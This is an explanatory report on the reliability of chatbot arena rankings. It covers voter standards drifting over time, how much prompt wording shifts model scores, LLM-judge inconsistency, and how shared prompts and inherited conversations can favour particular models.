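The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when users cast 92% of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month. The share rose for all 14 model pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Chen and colleagues explain the rise with a simple model in which each voter has a minimum standard and rejects both answers when neither meets it. As the voter gets used to better chatbots, the standard rises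 and the same answers begin to fail.

The change doesn't show in site-wide figures. An average Arena model from August 2024 would be expected to beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

When voters picked a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend. Within the uncertainty, that share could have changed by about 2 points either way over those months, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The evidence for a stable ranking doesn't extend to 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points, though on few votes. The share is also an average over all pairs, so some pairs could have moved in opposite directions.

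The drift can affect scores even when the models' order is stable. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the decisive votes, and a site counts every tie and every "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, as Chen and colleagues do in their ratings. If the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56%, roughly the drop in 2024, the stronger model's lead shrinks from 83 points to 66, even though it still wins two-thirds of the decisive votes.

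### Prompts without their text

Chen and colleagues attribute the rise in "both are bad" votes to the voters because they found no other sufficient cause. Compared with their own earlier votes, voters chose "both are bad" more often, by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, but this estimate is less certain because it rests on 11,642 votes. Newcomers' first votes were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month. Meeting a strong model in one battle didn't make people harsher in the next, so their standards seem to change slowly. The log identifies voters only by network address, which several people may share.

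The rise also persisted in checks on changes to the website and on how developers ran their models. It ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month across 28 versions of the analysis.

The prompts are harder to rule out as an explanation for the monthly rise, because the log contains neither prompts nor answers. It does record each prompt's language and length, whether it involves code or mathematics, and seven tags that a language model assigned for qualities such as specificity, complexity and creativity. Adjusting for language and the tags reduced the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points, and also adjusting for length and the number of turns reduced it to 1.57. For easy, single-turn English prompts, the rise was 1.30 points.

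These controls capture wording only indirectly. Length would distinguish the eight-word Lisbon request from the structured version, and the specificity tag might too. Neither would detect that people had stopped explaining what they wanted, or had begun to put several demands into a sentence of the same length. The "same voter" comparison doesn't solve this either, because people may change how they write prompts as they gain experience. Chen and colleagues found a similar rise of 1.61 points among prompts flagged in the log as frequent repeats, but the margin of error includes zero. Without the text, they couldn't check that the same prompts appeared at both ends of the period.

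Unmeasured features of the prompts would need to be an estimated 36 times as important as the measured ones to explain away the trend. This estimate depends on how much of the variation in votes a complete description of the prompts is assumed to explain. The prompt and conversation controls account for only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. If a complete description explained 10%, unmeasured features would need to be only about 2.7 times as important. Adding the controls hardly changes the trend, but this is less reassuring because they explain so little.

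Something besides the voters seems to have changed. Llama 3 70B has fixed weights, yet its answers grew 5.9% longer each month, even after the researchers controlled for opponent, prompt length and whether the prompt was in English. Either someone changed how the site ran the model or users were sending it different prompts. Only eight of the 40 models tested passed a check for stable answer length. In comparisons between those eight, "both are bad" votes still rose by 1.16 points a month, so such changes can't explain the whole trend, but they may explain some of it.

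Rising standards are the most likely main cause. The rise appears in every major language, for both weak and strong pairs, and among both newcomers and regulars. How much of the 1.71 points comes from changes in prompts is unknown.

### Using old models as an anchor

Old models can help correct for the drift even if nobody knows its cause. Chen and colleagues took 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they calculated how much the share of "both are bad" votes had risen each month among pairs that included it, then subtracted the rise among pairs that didn't. If the share rose by 8 points for GPT-4's pairs and by 7 points for all other pairs, GPT-4's corrected rise would be 1 point.

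Before this correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. After it, the average rise was 0.19 points, and only three models still had a significant rise. A site could use the method to tell whether a model had really declined if it kept some old models in circulation. This is harder on Arena because it retires older models and because it decided in May 2026 to start counting votes that it collects in a different way.

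The correction removes anything that affects all models alike, including prompts becoming harder for every model. This makes comparisons over time fairer but does not show whether the voters or the prompts changed. The correction would also miss a change in wording that hurt one model more than the others, and that model would appear to have declined.

Chen and colleagues note that saved prompts and answers would make a stricter anchor than frozen models. A site could show the same battles to new voters every few months, much as the Berkeley experts voted on the 160 battles a second time. If the share of "both are bad" votes still rose, neither the prompts nor the models could be the cause. However, the new voters would be judging other people's requests, so they would know no more than the experts did about what a user meant by "cheap".

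## How much does rewording a prompt change a model's results?

An arena vote can't show what would have happened if the user had worded the prompt differently, so researchers study this with fixed tasks. They write each task in several ways, give every version to the same models and compare the results. Some studies have found almost no effect, while others have found differences of up to 76 percentage points. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies reworded and how they marked the answers.

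### Scores that move and models that change places

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results change when the wording changes and the task does not. Researchers usually measure how far each model's score moves, and whether the models change places. Suppose four models do the same set of travel-planning tasks in each of the three Lisbon styles from the first section, and get these invented marks out of 100:

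| Model | Terse | Conversational | Structured | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 58 | 68 | 78 | 10 |
| C | 66 | 67 | 68 | 1 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 70 | 10 |

The last column measures the spread of each model's scores. To compare the rankings, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (K × (K² − 1))

Here K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under two wordings. ρ is 1 if the order is the same under both wordings and −1 if it is reversed. Between the terse and conversational wordings, A and B each move one place and C moves two, so the values of d² add up to 6 and ρ is 0.4. ρ is 0.8 between conversational and structured, and −0.2 between terse and structured. The average over the three pairs is 0.33.

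The two measures, change in score and change in rank, can disagree. C's score changes least across the wordings, yet C is involved in every change in rank. The other models' scores each move by 20 points, but their order relative to one another stays the same.

### Colons, quotation marks and synonyms

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed formatting details such as spacing and separators but kept the words of each prompt, which included a few solved examples. The largest gap between two formats was 76 accuracy points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the sensitivity. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the researchers questioned the practice of comparing models with a single arbitrary format.

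Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded benchmark prompts in *State of What Art?*. Benchmarks usually insert every question into one fixed template, such as "Write a word that lacks the letter ___". The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write alternative templates for 25 tasks and checked them by hand, which left about 240 or 175 per task, depending on the benchmark. They added 14 tasks for which other researchers had already written alternatives. They collected about 6.5 million answers, mainly from 16 open models.

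The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every template gives the same order. With hundreds of templates, W nearly equals the average of Spearman's ρ over all pairs. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder ones. On one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one template and ninth under another, though the researchers chose that pair because its rankings disagreed most.

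A single synonym could help one model and hurt another. When the template changed from "Write a word that excludes the letter" to "Write a word that lacks the letter", Flan-T5-XL improved from 19% to 81%, while the smaller Flan-T5-large fell from 54% to 12%. These scores are all multiples of 1/26, so the test probably had only one question per letter of the alphabet, but chance alone is unlikely to produce differences this large. OpenAI's models were also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly identified the longer of two words 4% of the time with one template, and 70% of the time after the researchers put quotation marks around the words.

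### Average and best wordings

Since one template can be so misleading, Mizrahi and colleagues propose scoring a model over many. Their average score is the mean over all wordings:

average = (score with wording 1 + … + score with wording n) / n

Their best-wording score is the highest of the n scores. In the invented table, A has an average of 70 and a best score of 80, while C has an average of 67 and a best score of 68. The average suits a model that may be given any wording, while the best-wording score suits a company that will write one template for its product and can search for a good one. They also define a combined score, which multiplies the best score by 1 minus the gap between best and average. This gives A 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 and C 0.68 × 0.99 = 0.67.

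Whether to report a model's best score or its average across wordings matters when the model fails on most wordings. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest score with their best wordings, 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% across wordings.

The score of the best of many prompt wordings is partly luck, like the score of the best of many private versions on Arena, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to test the chosen wording on new questions. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 prompts on five random samples of questions. For Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini, with 200 mathematics questions per sample, the prompt rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 between samples, yet three different prompts came first across the five samples. The good prompts scored too close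 together to separate, although the bad ones did consistently badly.

Developers could also choose wording that favors their own model. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) could make any of six embedding models rank first by using that model's best prompts and the other models' worst.

Testing 1,000 questions under 100 templates requires 100,000 answers from each model. PromptEval, which Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) present in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, needs only a small fraction of them. It fits a formula much like Bradley-Terry, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on one number for the template and another for the difficulty of the question. It then uses the formula to predict the missing results, and averages the real and predicted results for each template to estimate all 100 scores. A tester can use these scores to find the median,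 the worst tenth or the whole distribution.

### When the marking is at fault

Some of the early results may be due more to how answers were marked than to the models themselves. For example, a template might ask for the answer in the form "I have chosen option B", while the marking program checks how likely the model was to start its answer with each option's letter. A model that would have begun with "I" can then lose the mark even if it would have chosen correctly. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that mistakes of this kind cause much of the reported sensitivity to wording.

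They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. They marked the answers first with the usual programs and then with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and judged whether the last two matched. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the LLM judge the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the new range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation; 1.7 is probably meant.)

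The rankings became more consistent too. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models, which are the only ones that both methods could mark on these tests:

| Multiple-choice test | Marking program | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. The average would be 0.92 if 60% of template pairs gave the same ranking and the rest differed by one such swap. However, ARC-Challenge is the most favourable case, and the order changed a lot on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Adding the three commercial models raised the average correlation on GPQA Diamond from 0.50 to 0.90, probably because they were so far ahead of the open models that changing the template could not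 put them behind.

Two other results support Hua and colleagues. On a mathematics benchmark whose marking program already recognised equivalent answers, the rankings were stable with either method, at about 0.96. The use of newer models also doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the standard deviation for Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of the same generation as those in the early studies, fell from 14 points to 2 under the LLM judge.

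The results of Mizrahi and colleagues also fit this explanation. They used strict marking, but for the 15 harder tasks they added an example of the expected answer format to every template, and the rankings agreed better on those tasks. The tasks and models also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

A model's average score can stay stable when a prompt is reworded, even if the rewording changes which questions it gets right, because the gains and losses largely cancel over a whole benchmark. Hua and colleagues had three students mark 600 answers per benchmark, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. For the other 27%, the result varied with the template. On GPQA Diamond, it varied for almost half of the questions. An arena user who types a request once sees only the result of that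 wording.

The experiment also differs from an arena in other ways. All six benchmarks have correct answers. GPT-4o wrote most of the templates, which reword the instructions around a question but not the question itself. One begins "Channel your inner detective". The judge gave two correct answers the same mark however different they were, and on some tests it was instructed to ignore any explanation. An arena voter might strongly prefer the clearer or friendlier of the two. Hua and colleagues therefore show that rewording an instruction seldom changes how many exam questions a model gets right, but they didn't test whether it changes which of two itineraries a parent would choose.

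### Typos hurt more than paraphrases

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), at Meta and elsewhere, tested newer models and reworded the questions themselves. They added typos, split or merged words, padded prompts with blank lines and quotation marks, inserted extra context such as a persona, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the text. In the samples they checked, 99.8% of the altered questions still contained everything needed to answer. The next table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original wording to the worst variant of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

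| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

For most models, paraphrasing made little difference, which agrees with Hua and colleagues. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's paraphrase may make a question easier by putting it into more standard language. Careless typing lowered every model's scores, including those of the two commercial models. These results are for the worst variants of each type, so typical falls are smaller. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2 points. Letting it reason before answering reduced its average fall under three word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

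A single change to the prompt altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, but even a swap between two nearly equal models counts. The rank correlations are more informative because they show how much the order changed. Without solved examples in the prompt, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left a correlation of about 0.9 with the original ranking, while padding with quotation marks or blank lines lowered it to about 0.65. Padding hurt some models far more than others, which changed their order.

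Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in right and wrong answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance within questions

The variance in a model's results has two parts. One comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other from the model getting the same question right under one wording and wrong under another. The second part made up about half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These are shares of the variance, not of the score. A model with 90% accuracy would reach a share of half if it had a 50% chance of getting each of 18% of the questions right and its results on the rest never changed. The shares may also be too high, because the researchers ran each version once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from chance.

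Models have probably become less sensitive to rewording over time. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models on multiple-choice questions by measuring how each combination of words in a question affects the model's answer. Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, were less sensitive. But the effects of word combinations often changed between prompt templates even when the answer stayed the same.

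### Tasks with no right answer

Fewer experiments have reworded open-ended requests. In 2024 Cao and colleagues published RobustAlpacaEval. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) explains that it rewords each request separately. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the best and worst wordings reached 45 points for Llama 2 70B Chat, which scored only 9.4% with the worst. Some of that gap must be luck, as in any comparison between a best and a worst result.

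*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) tested ten current models on a creative task, describing an alien creature. Three LLM judges counted how many of ten features, such as symmetry and movement, differed from those of animals on Earth. The study used six versions of the basic request, all written by hand. The table shows the average counts for five of the models under four of these versions.

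| Model | "a creature that lives on an alien planet" | "an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth" | "a living being that evolved on a planet other than Earth" | "a creature found on an alien world" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 6.9 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.5 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
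| GPT-6 Astra | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.3 |

The word "organism" raised all ten models' scores, by 2.4 features on average, but their ranking stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.88. The "alien world" version changed scores by 0.7 on average but changed the ranking more, with a correlation of 0.66. Qwen3.8 dropped from fourth to ninth. Across all pairs of wordings, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75.

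Chance accounts for part of this. Each model wrote 30 answers to the original request but only ten to each of the others, and the confidence intervals in the paper suggest that an average of ten answers could easily be off by most of a point. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 in the last two columns is smaller than that. "Organism" may also have changed the task slightly, since plants and fungi are organisms but few people would call them creatures. The score also counts unusual features and doesn't measure whether anyone likes the description. Still, current models clearly respond to small differences in the wording of an open-ended request.

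Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, covered more kinds of task. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, including paraphrases, changes of style, vaguer versions, and versions with irrelevant background or many typos. Qwen-plus answered every variant, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. The standard deviation of scores across wordings was about 13 points for code and mathematics, 14 for logic puzzles, and 9 for creative writing and health questions.

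Open-ended tasks were therefore somewhat less sensitive here. But the researchers told the judge to give different scores for even subtle differences, which would spread out the scores regardless of how much the wording mattered. They also didn't repeat any wording to see how much the answers varied by chance, and only one model answered the prompts, so there is no ranking to compare across wordings.

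They then rewrote prompts automatically, adding technical terms and explicit instructions, much as the structured Lisbon request does. The spread shrank on all six types of task. The judge's average mark rose from 77 to 83 for code but fell from 79 to 73 for creative writing, where the more exact requests also made the stories more alike.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

An LLM judge has its own prompt, which tells it how to grade answers. Rewording that prompt is a separate experiment from rewording the user's prompt. When only the judge's prompt changes, the models' answers stay the same, so any change in the results comes from the grading.

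Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five versions of each set of marking instructions. For example, one version asks whether a response is "understandable" and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. Agreement was 0.89 across five runs with the same instructions, at a setting that almost removes randomness. Across the five versions, it averaged 0.40 in the results table, although the paper's text also gives 0.24. Human markers who read the same versions reached 0.80.

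The effect on rankings depended on the task. The researchers ranked four models under each version and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, another rank correlation. When the judge marked the correctness of factual answers, τ was 0.18, and three versions each displaced the model that ranked first under the original. On one set of everyday dialogues, τ was 1.00, meaning that the order never changed. This may seem surprising, since correctness sounds easier to judge than the quality of a conversation. The four models may have scored closer together on the factual questions, so that small changes in marking could reorder them.

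A model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers even when its instructions don't change. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. A second version of the instructions changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases, but that is a small sample, and Yagubyan had deliberately chosen pairs of similar quality.

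These results make it harder to use LLM judges to study users' wording. Hua and colleagues reworded the questions but kept the judge's instructions fixed, so their judge couldn't add this kind of variation. They also checked the judge against people and found close agreement, with a kappa of 0.92. A judge of preference would be harder to check, and would have to see some version of the request. If it sees the terse Lisbon note with one pair of answers and the structured request with another, the wording may affect its preferences as well as the answers. Xie and colleagues avoided this by always showing the judge the original instruction, but such a judge may give a lower score to an answer that suits a vaguer or more casual version because it doesn't suit the original.

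### From test wordings to users' own prompts

Researchers try to keep a prompt's meaning fixed when they reword it, but users who write tersely often leave out facts. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, distinguishes prompt sensitivity from what it calls specification fragility, in which a model goes wrong because the request is vague or incomplete. For example, no paraphrase experiment covers a request for Lisbon travel advice that omits that a six-year-old is coming, because its designers would reject it as a different task. A careless model might respond to such a request by recommending nightclubs instead of asking who is travelling.

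The evidence suggests that rephrasing alone has little effect on the average scores of recent models, at least on questions with right answers. GPT-5 is an exception, though it was tested with very little reasoning. Errors in the prompt affect scores more, and arena prompts surely contain many of them. However, the typos in these studies were generated by programs, and real ones may be easier to read because people often correct a word when they notice they have garbled it.

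The studies of phrasing described here were mainly or entirely in English, but many arena prompts are in other languages. Translating a request from English into Hungarian could change a model's answer more than paraphrasing it would, even if the meaning stays the same, because the model may have learned from far less Hungarian text.

The evidence only partly covers the effect of adding background information to a prompt. Romanou and colleagues found that added context lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than 2 points and GPT-5's by nearly 5. That context was not meant to change the answer, but users often mention their job, their budget or what they have already tried because they want it to change the answer.

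The mix of wordings also differs from real use. Researchers usually give each of their versions equal weight, so a model's average over 12 templates written by GPT-4o may be far from its average over the ways people write. Real differences often occur together, as when someone in a hurry makes typos, leaves out facts and skips punctuation in the same message. Romanou and colleagues tested pairs of changes on one small model, Qwen3 8B, and some pairs lowered its MMLU accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change did alone. The result depended on which change they made first.

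## Does giving both models the same prompt cancel the effect of wording?

Rewording a prompt can change a model's score, but both models in a battle answer the same prompt. The wording therefore affects the vote only if it helps or hurts one model more than the other.

### What drops out and what stays

One way to see this is to split the quality of an answer into parts:

quality = model + task + wording + (model × task) + (model × wording) + chance

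The first three parts are the model's general strength, the difficulty of the task, and how much the wording helps or harms models in general. The × marks an interaction, not multiplication. A model-by-wording interaction is the extra help or harm that a wording gives to one particular model. Chance covers the variation between a model's answers to the same prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses an equation of this kind to find which parts of an evaluation cause most of its error.

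Here are invented marks for the two answers to the terse Lisbon prompt:

| Part | Left model | Right model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| Task | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Terse wording | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Model × task | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Model × wording | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Chance | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| **Total** | **54** | **45** | **9** |

The shared effects of the task and the wording lower each model's score by 18 marks, so they don't affect the difference. The model-by-wording interaction accounts for 6 marks of the left model's 9-mark lead. If the structured wording reversed that interaction and luck stayed the same, the right model would win by 3 marks.

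The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two models' scores, so anything that raises or lowers both equally also cancels out. But wording that helps every model doesn't always help them equally. A very clear request might shrink the stronger model's lead, because that model has less room to improve. Both answers might then be so close to perfect that voters can't tell which is better, as when both models correctly name the capital of France.

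Giving both models the same prompt still makes the comparison much less noisy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, likens it to giving two students the same exam instead of exams from different years. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two typical models is about 6 percentage points when they answer different questions and 4 when they answer the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this reduction "free" because it needs no extra questions.

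Wang also measured what remains after the subtraction. Across many benchmarks, chance in the models' answers usually contributed more to it than the tendency of different models to do well on different questions. That tendency includes both kinds of interaction, so on tests with right answers, the interactions are usually smaller than the effect of chance on a single answer. Unlike chance, though, interactions may not average out with enough data.

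### A test that can name either winner

Suppose model A beats model B on 65% of terse prompts and 45% of detailed ones. If d is the share of detailed prompts, A's overall win rate is

65% × (1 − d) + 45% × d = 65% − 20% × d

which equals 50% when d is 0.75.

| Share of detailed prompts | A's win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | +108 |
| 25% | 60% | +70 |
| 50% | 55% | +35 |
| 75% | 50% | 0 |
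| 100% | 45% | −35 |

A wins on a benchmark that words every question tersely, and B wins on one that words every question in detail, even though each benchmark gives both models identical prompts. Using both wordings equally often would put A ahead by 35 points, but that result depends on the choice of an equal split, and users might write detailed prompts three times as often as terse ones.

The example also shows that the "model" part of the equation depends on the mix of wordings, because a model's general strength is always an average over some mix. When terse and detailed prompts are equally common, A is generally stronger than B and has an extra advantage on terse prompts. When 75% of prompts are detailed, the same results make the two models equally strong overall, each suited to a different wording.

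### Errors that average out and errors that don't

An arena collects thousands of wordings, which helps if their effects on the two models are unrelated from one user to the next. Some users' wording favors A and some favors B, but the win rate stabilizes as votes accumulate. Arena's confidence intervals already account for this noise. Each decisive vote is either a win or a loss, so the variance of independent votes depends only on the overall win rate, however much the wordings vary.

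Votes from the same person aren't fully independent. Suppose each user's way of writing typically moves A's chance of beating B up or down by 10 percentage points. If each user voted on that pair ten times, the true standard error would be about 17% larger than the simple formula gives. With three votes per user it would be only 4% larger, and the average Arena user had cast fewer than three by January 2024. When benchmark questions come in related groups, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within each group. The same method could group votes by user.

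A shared habit is a bigger problem. If most users write in a way that suits A, each new vote repeats the same advantage. The error in A's measured win rate follows roughly this formula:

error² = (scatter of single votes ÷ number of votes) + (variance between wordings ÷ number of independent wordings)

If A's win rate typically varies by 5 percentage points between wordings, an estimate from 10,000 votes on a single template has an error of 5 points, almost all of it from the wording. The error falls to 0.7 points if the votes are spread over 100 independent wordings, and to 0.5 with 10,000. An arena's 10,000 prompts may contain far fewer independent wordings, even though nearly all of them differ, if the people who wrote them learned to write prompts in the same way.

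Messing shows how confidence intervals can fail when they leave out the second term. Three LLM judges, each with five versions of its instructions, compared the answers from 4,676 Arena battles. Intervals based on one judge and one version worked reasonably well with 100 battles. With 2,000 battles, the 95% intervals contained the average over all the judges and versions only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed but were still centred on the wrong value. Messing varied the judges' instructions, not the users' prompts, but the arithmetic is the same.

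### Prompts that suit one model

Many arena users probably learned to write prompts on ChatGPT. Suppose that 60% of voters did, and that their phrasing raises an OpenAI model's chance of beating an equally good rival from 50% to 52%. The model would then win 51.2% of its battles against that rival and gain about 8 rating points, more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026. With a million votes, the margin of error would be less than a point, so the false lead would appear statistically significant.

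No study has measured such an effect in an arena. The vote logs can't show it, because each battle uses one wording and the public data don't record which chatbot the voter normally uses. However, there is evidence for some of the steps.

People's habits with chatbots seem to last. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which follows users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and WildChat, reports that individuals change their behaviour very little. In the chat logs behind *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, users settled into ways of phrasing requests and reused them, but began experimenting again after switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. So a habit formed on one model may weaken when a clearly different model replaces it. An arena user doesn't know which two models are answering, which makes it hard to adapt to either.

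The best evidence that people fit their prompts to a particular model comes from image generators. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture in at least ten tries, using either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. Those with the newer model wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average. The researchers then ran both groups' prompts on both models and scored how closely the images matched the target, with 1 being a perfect match. The table shows the change in this score relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

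| Prompts from users of | On DALL-E 2 | On DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 | 0.0144 |

These differences are small, and even 0.0164 is only a fifth of a standard deviation. But DALL-E 3's lead is about 70% larger with its own users' prompts than with the other group's, even though both models receive the same prompts in each comparison. The extra detail clearly helped DALL-E 3, while the 0.0020 gain for DALL-E 2 could easily be chance. The models and the task are very different from those in a current text arena, and these participants could see each result and try again.

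Prompts tuned automatically for one language model show a similar pattern. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) started eight models with the same short instruction to find the best move in a chess puzzle, then used six automatic methods to improve the instruction for each model. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite began at 26.3% correct, behind GPT-5.6 Luna at 31.7% and Meta's Muse Spark at 31.9%. With its best method it reached 33.9%, ahead of both models even after their prompts had been optimized too.

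The study then tested the tuned prompts on other models. Of 49 swaps, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13 improved all seven other models, so much of its benefit might cancel when two models are compared using it. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite lowered accuracy for five of the seven models it was tested on. A prompt can therefore favor the model it was tuned for. But these prompts went well beyond wording by adding worked examples and advice about chess, so the results don't show that ordinary phrasing favors a model to the same degree.

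The experiment most like an arena is in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which rewrote benchmark prompts to suit imaginary users with different levels of expertise and had LLM judges compare pairs of answers. With the original prompts, the judges preferred GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model, to GPT-5.1 when judging for beginners and intermediate users. With the personalised prompts, GPT-5.1's win rate rose sharply. Plain paraphrases mostly left the ranking unchanged. The personalised prompts probably changed what the user was asking for as well as the wording, so the reversals may be due more to content than to phrasing.

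Arenas could test the idea using Jahani and colleagues' method. Regular users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would each write prompts for the same tasks, and every model would answer all the prompts. If each group's prompts favored the group's usual model, an arena's result would depend on which models its voters were used to prompting. Developers might also cause this effect, since training a model on its own users' conversations fits it to those users' habits.

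### Continuing another model's conversation

Arena evidence is better for another part of the input, the earlier conversation. When a user continues after voting, two new models receive the earlier answer as part of the conversation (see the first section). Counting these later votes lowered the Gemini models' scores and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

LMArena's 2025 analysis also shows that performance dropped for OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, rose for Llama 4 Maverick, and hardly changed for ChatGPT-4o. When the inherited answer came from another Gemini model, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less between the first vote and the second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined even less. A similar check among OpenAI's models gave mixed results.

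A weakness of the comparison is that people who continue after a vote may have longer or harder tasks than those who stop. A model could do worse on later votes because it handles those tasks badly, whichever model wrote the earlier answer. The family comparison is more convincing but not conclusive, since users who preferred a Gemini answer once may simply like Gemini's style.

A controlled experiment avoids both problems. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every answer in a conversation except the last, which a second model wrote. They tried all pairings of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two tests, and compared each result with the second model's performance when it had written all the answers itself. In Multi-IF, a test in which each turn adds an instruction that a program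 can check, switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. In CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the effects reached about 4 points on a 100-point scale. About a quarter of the pairings showed a statistically significant change, compared with the one in 20 or so expected by chance.

Khraishi and colleagues describe the effects with another sum:

change = average + influence of the first model + susceptibility of the second + remainder

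The average, the influence and the susceptibility together account for roughly 70% of the variation. When both models in a battle inherit the same answer, the average and the influence of the model that wrote it cancel out, but the difference between the two models' susceptibilities remains. On Multi-IF, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.7 points more than average from other models' conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.2 points less, so inheriting a conversation would shift a comparison between them by about 9 points in Gemini's favor.

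This reverses LMArena's pattern, in which Gemini models lost ground and a Claude model gained. But the Claude models were different versions, and following checkable instructions isn't the same as pleasing a voter. A model's susceptibility on one of the two tests was also only weakly correlated with its susceptibility on the other (about 0.2). Inherited conversations clearly affect models unequally, but which models they help seems to depend on the task.

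### Battles drawn from direct chats

Earlier conversations became more important in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from converted Direct chats, which have longer and harder prompts. Besides the advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns, Arena's changelog reports that these votes were biased toward the left-hand model.

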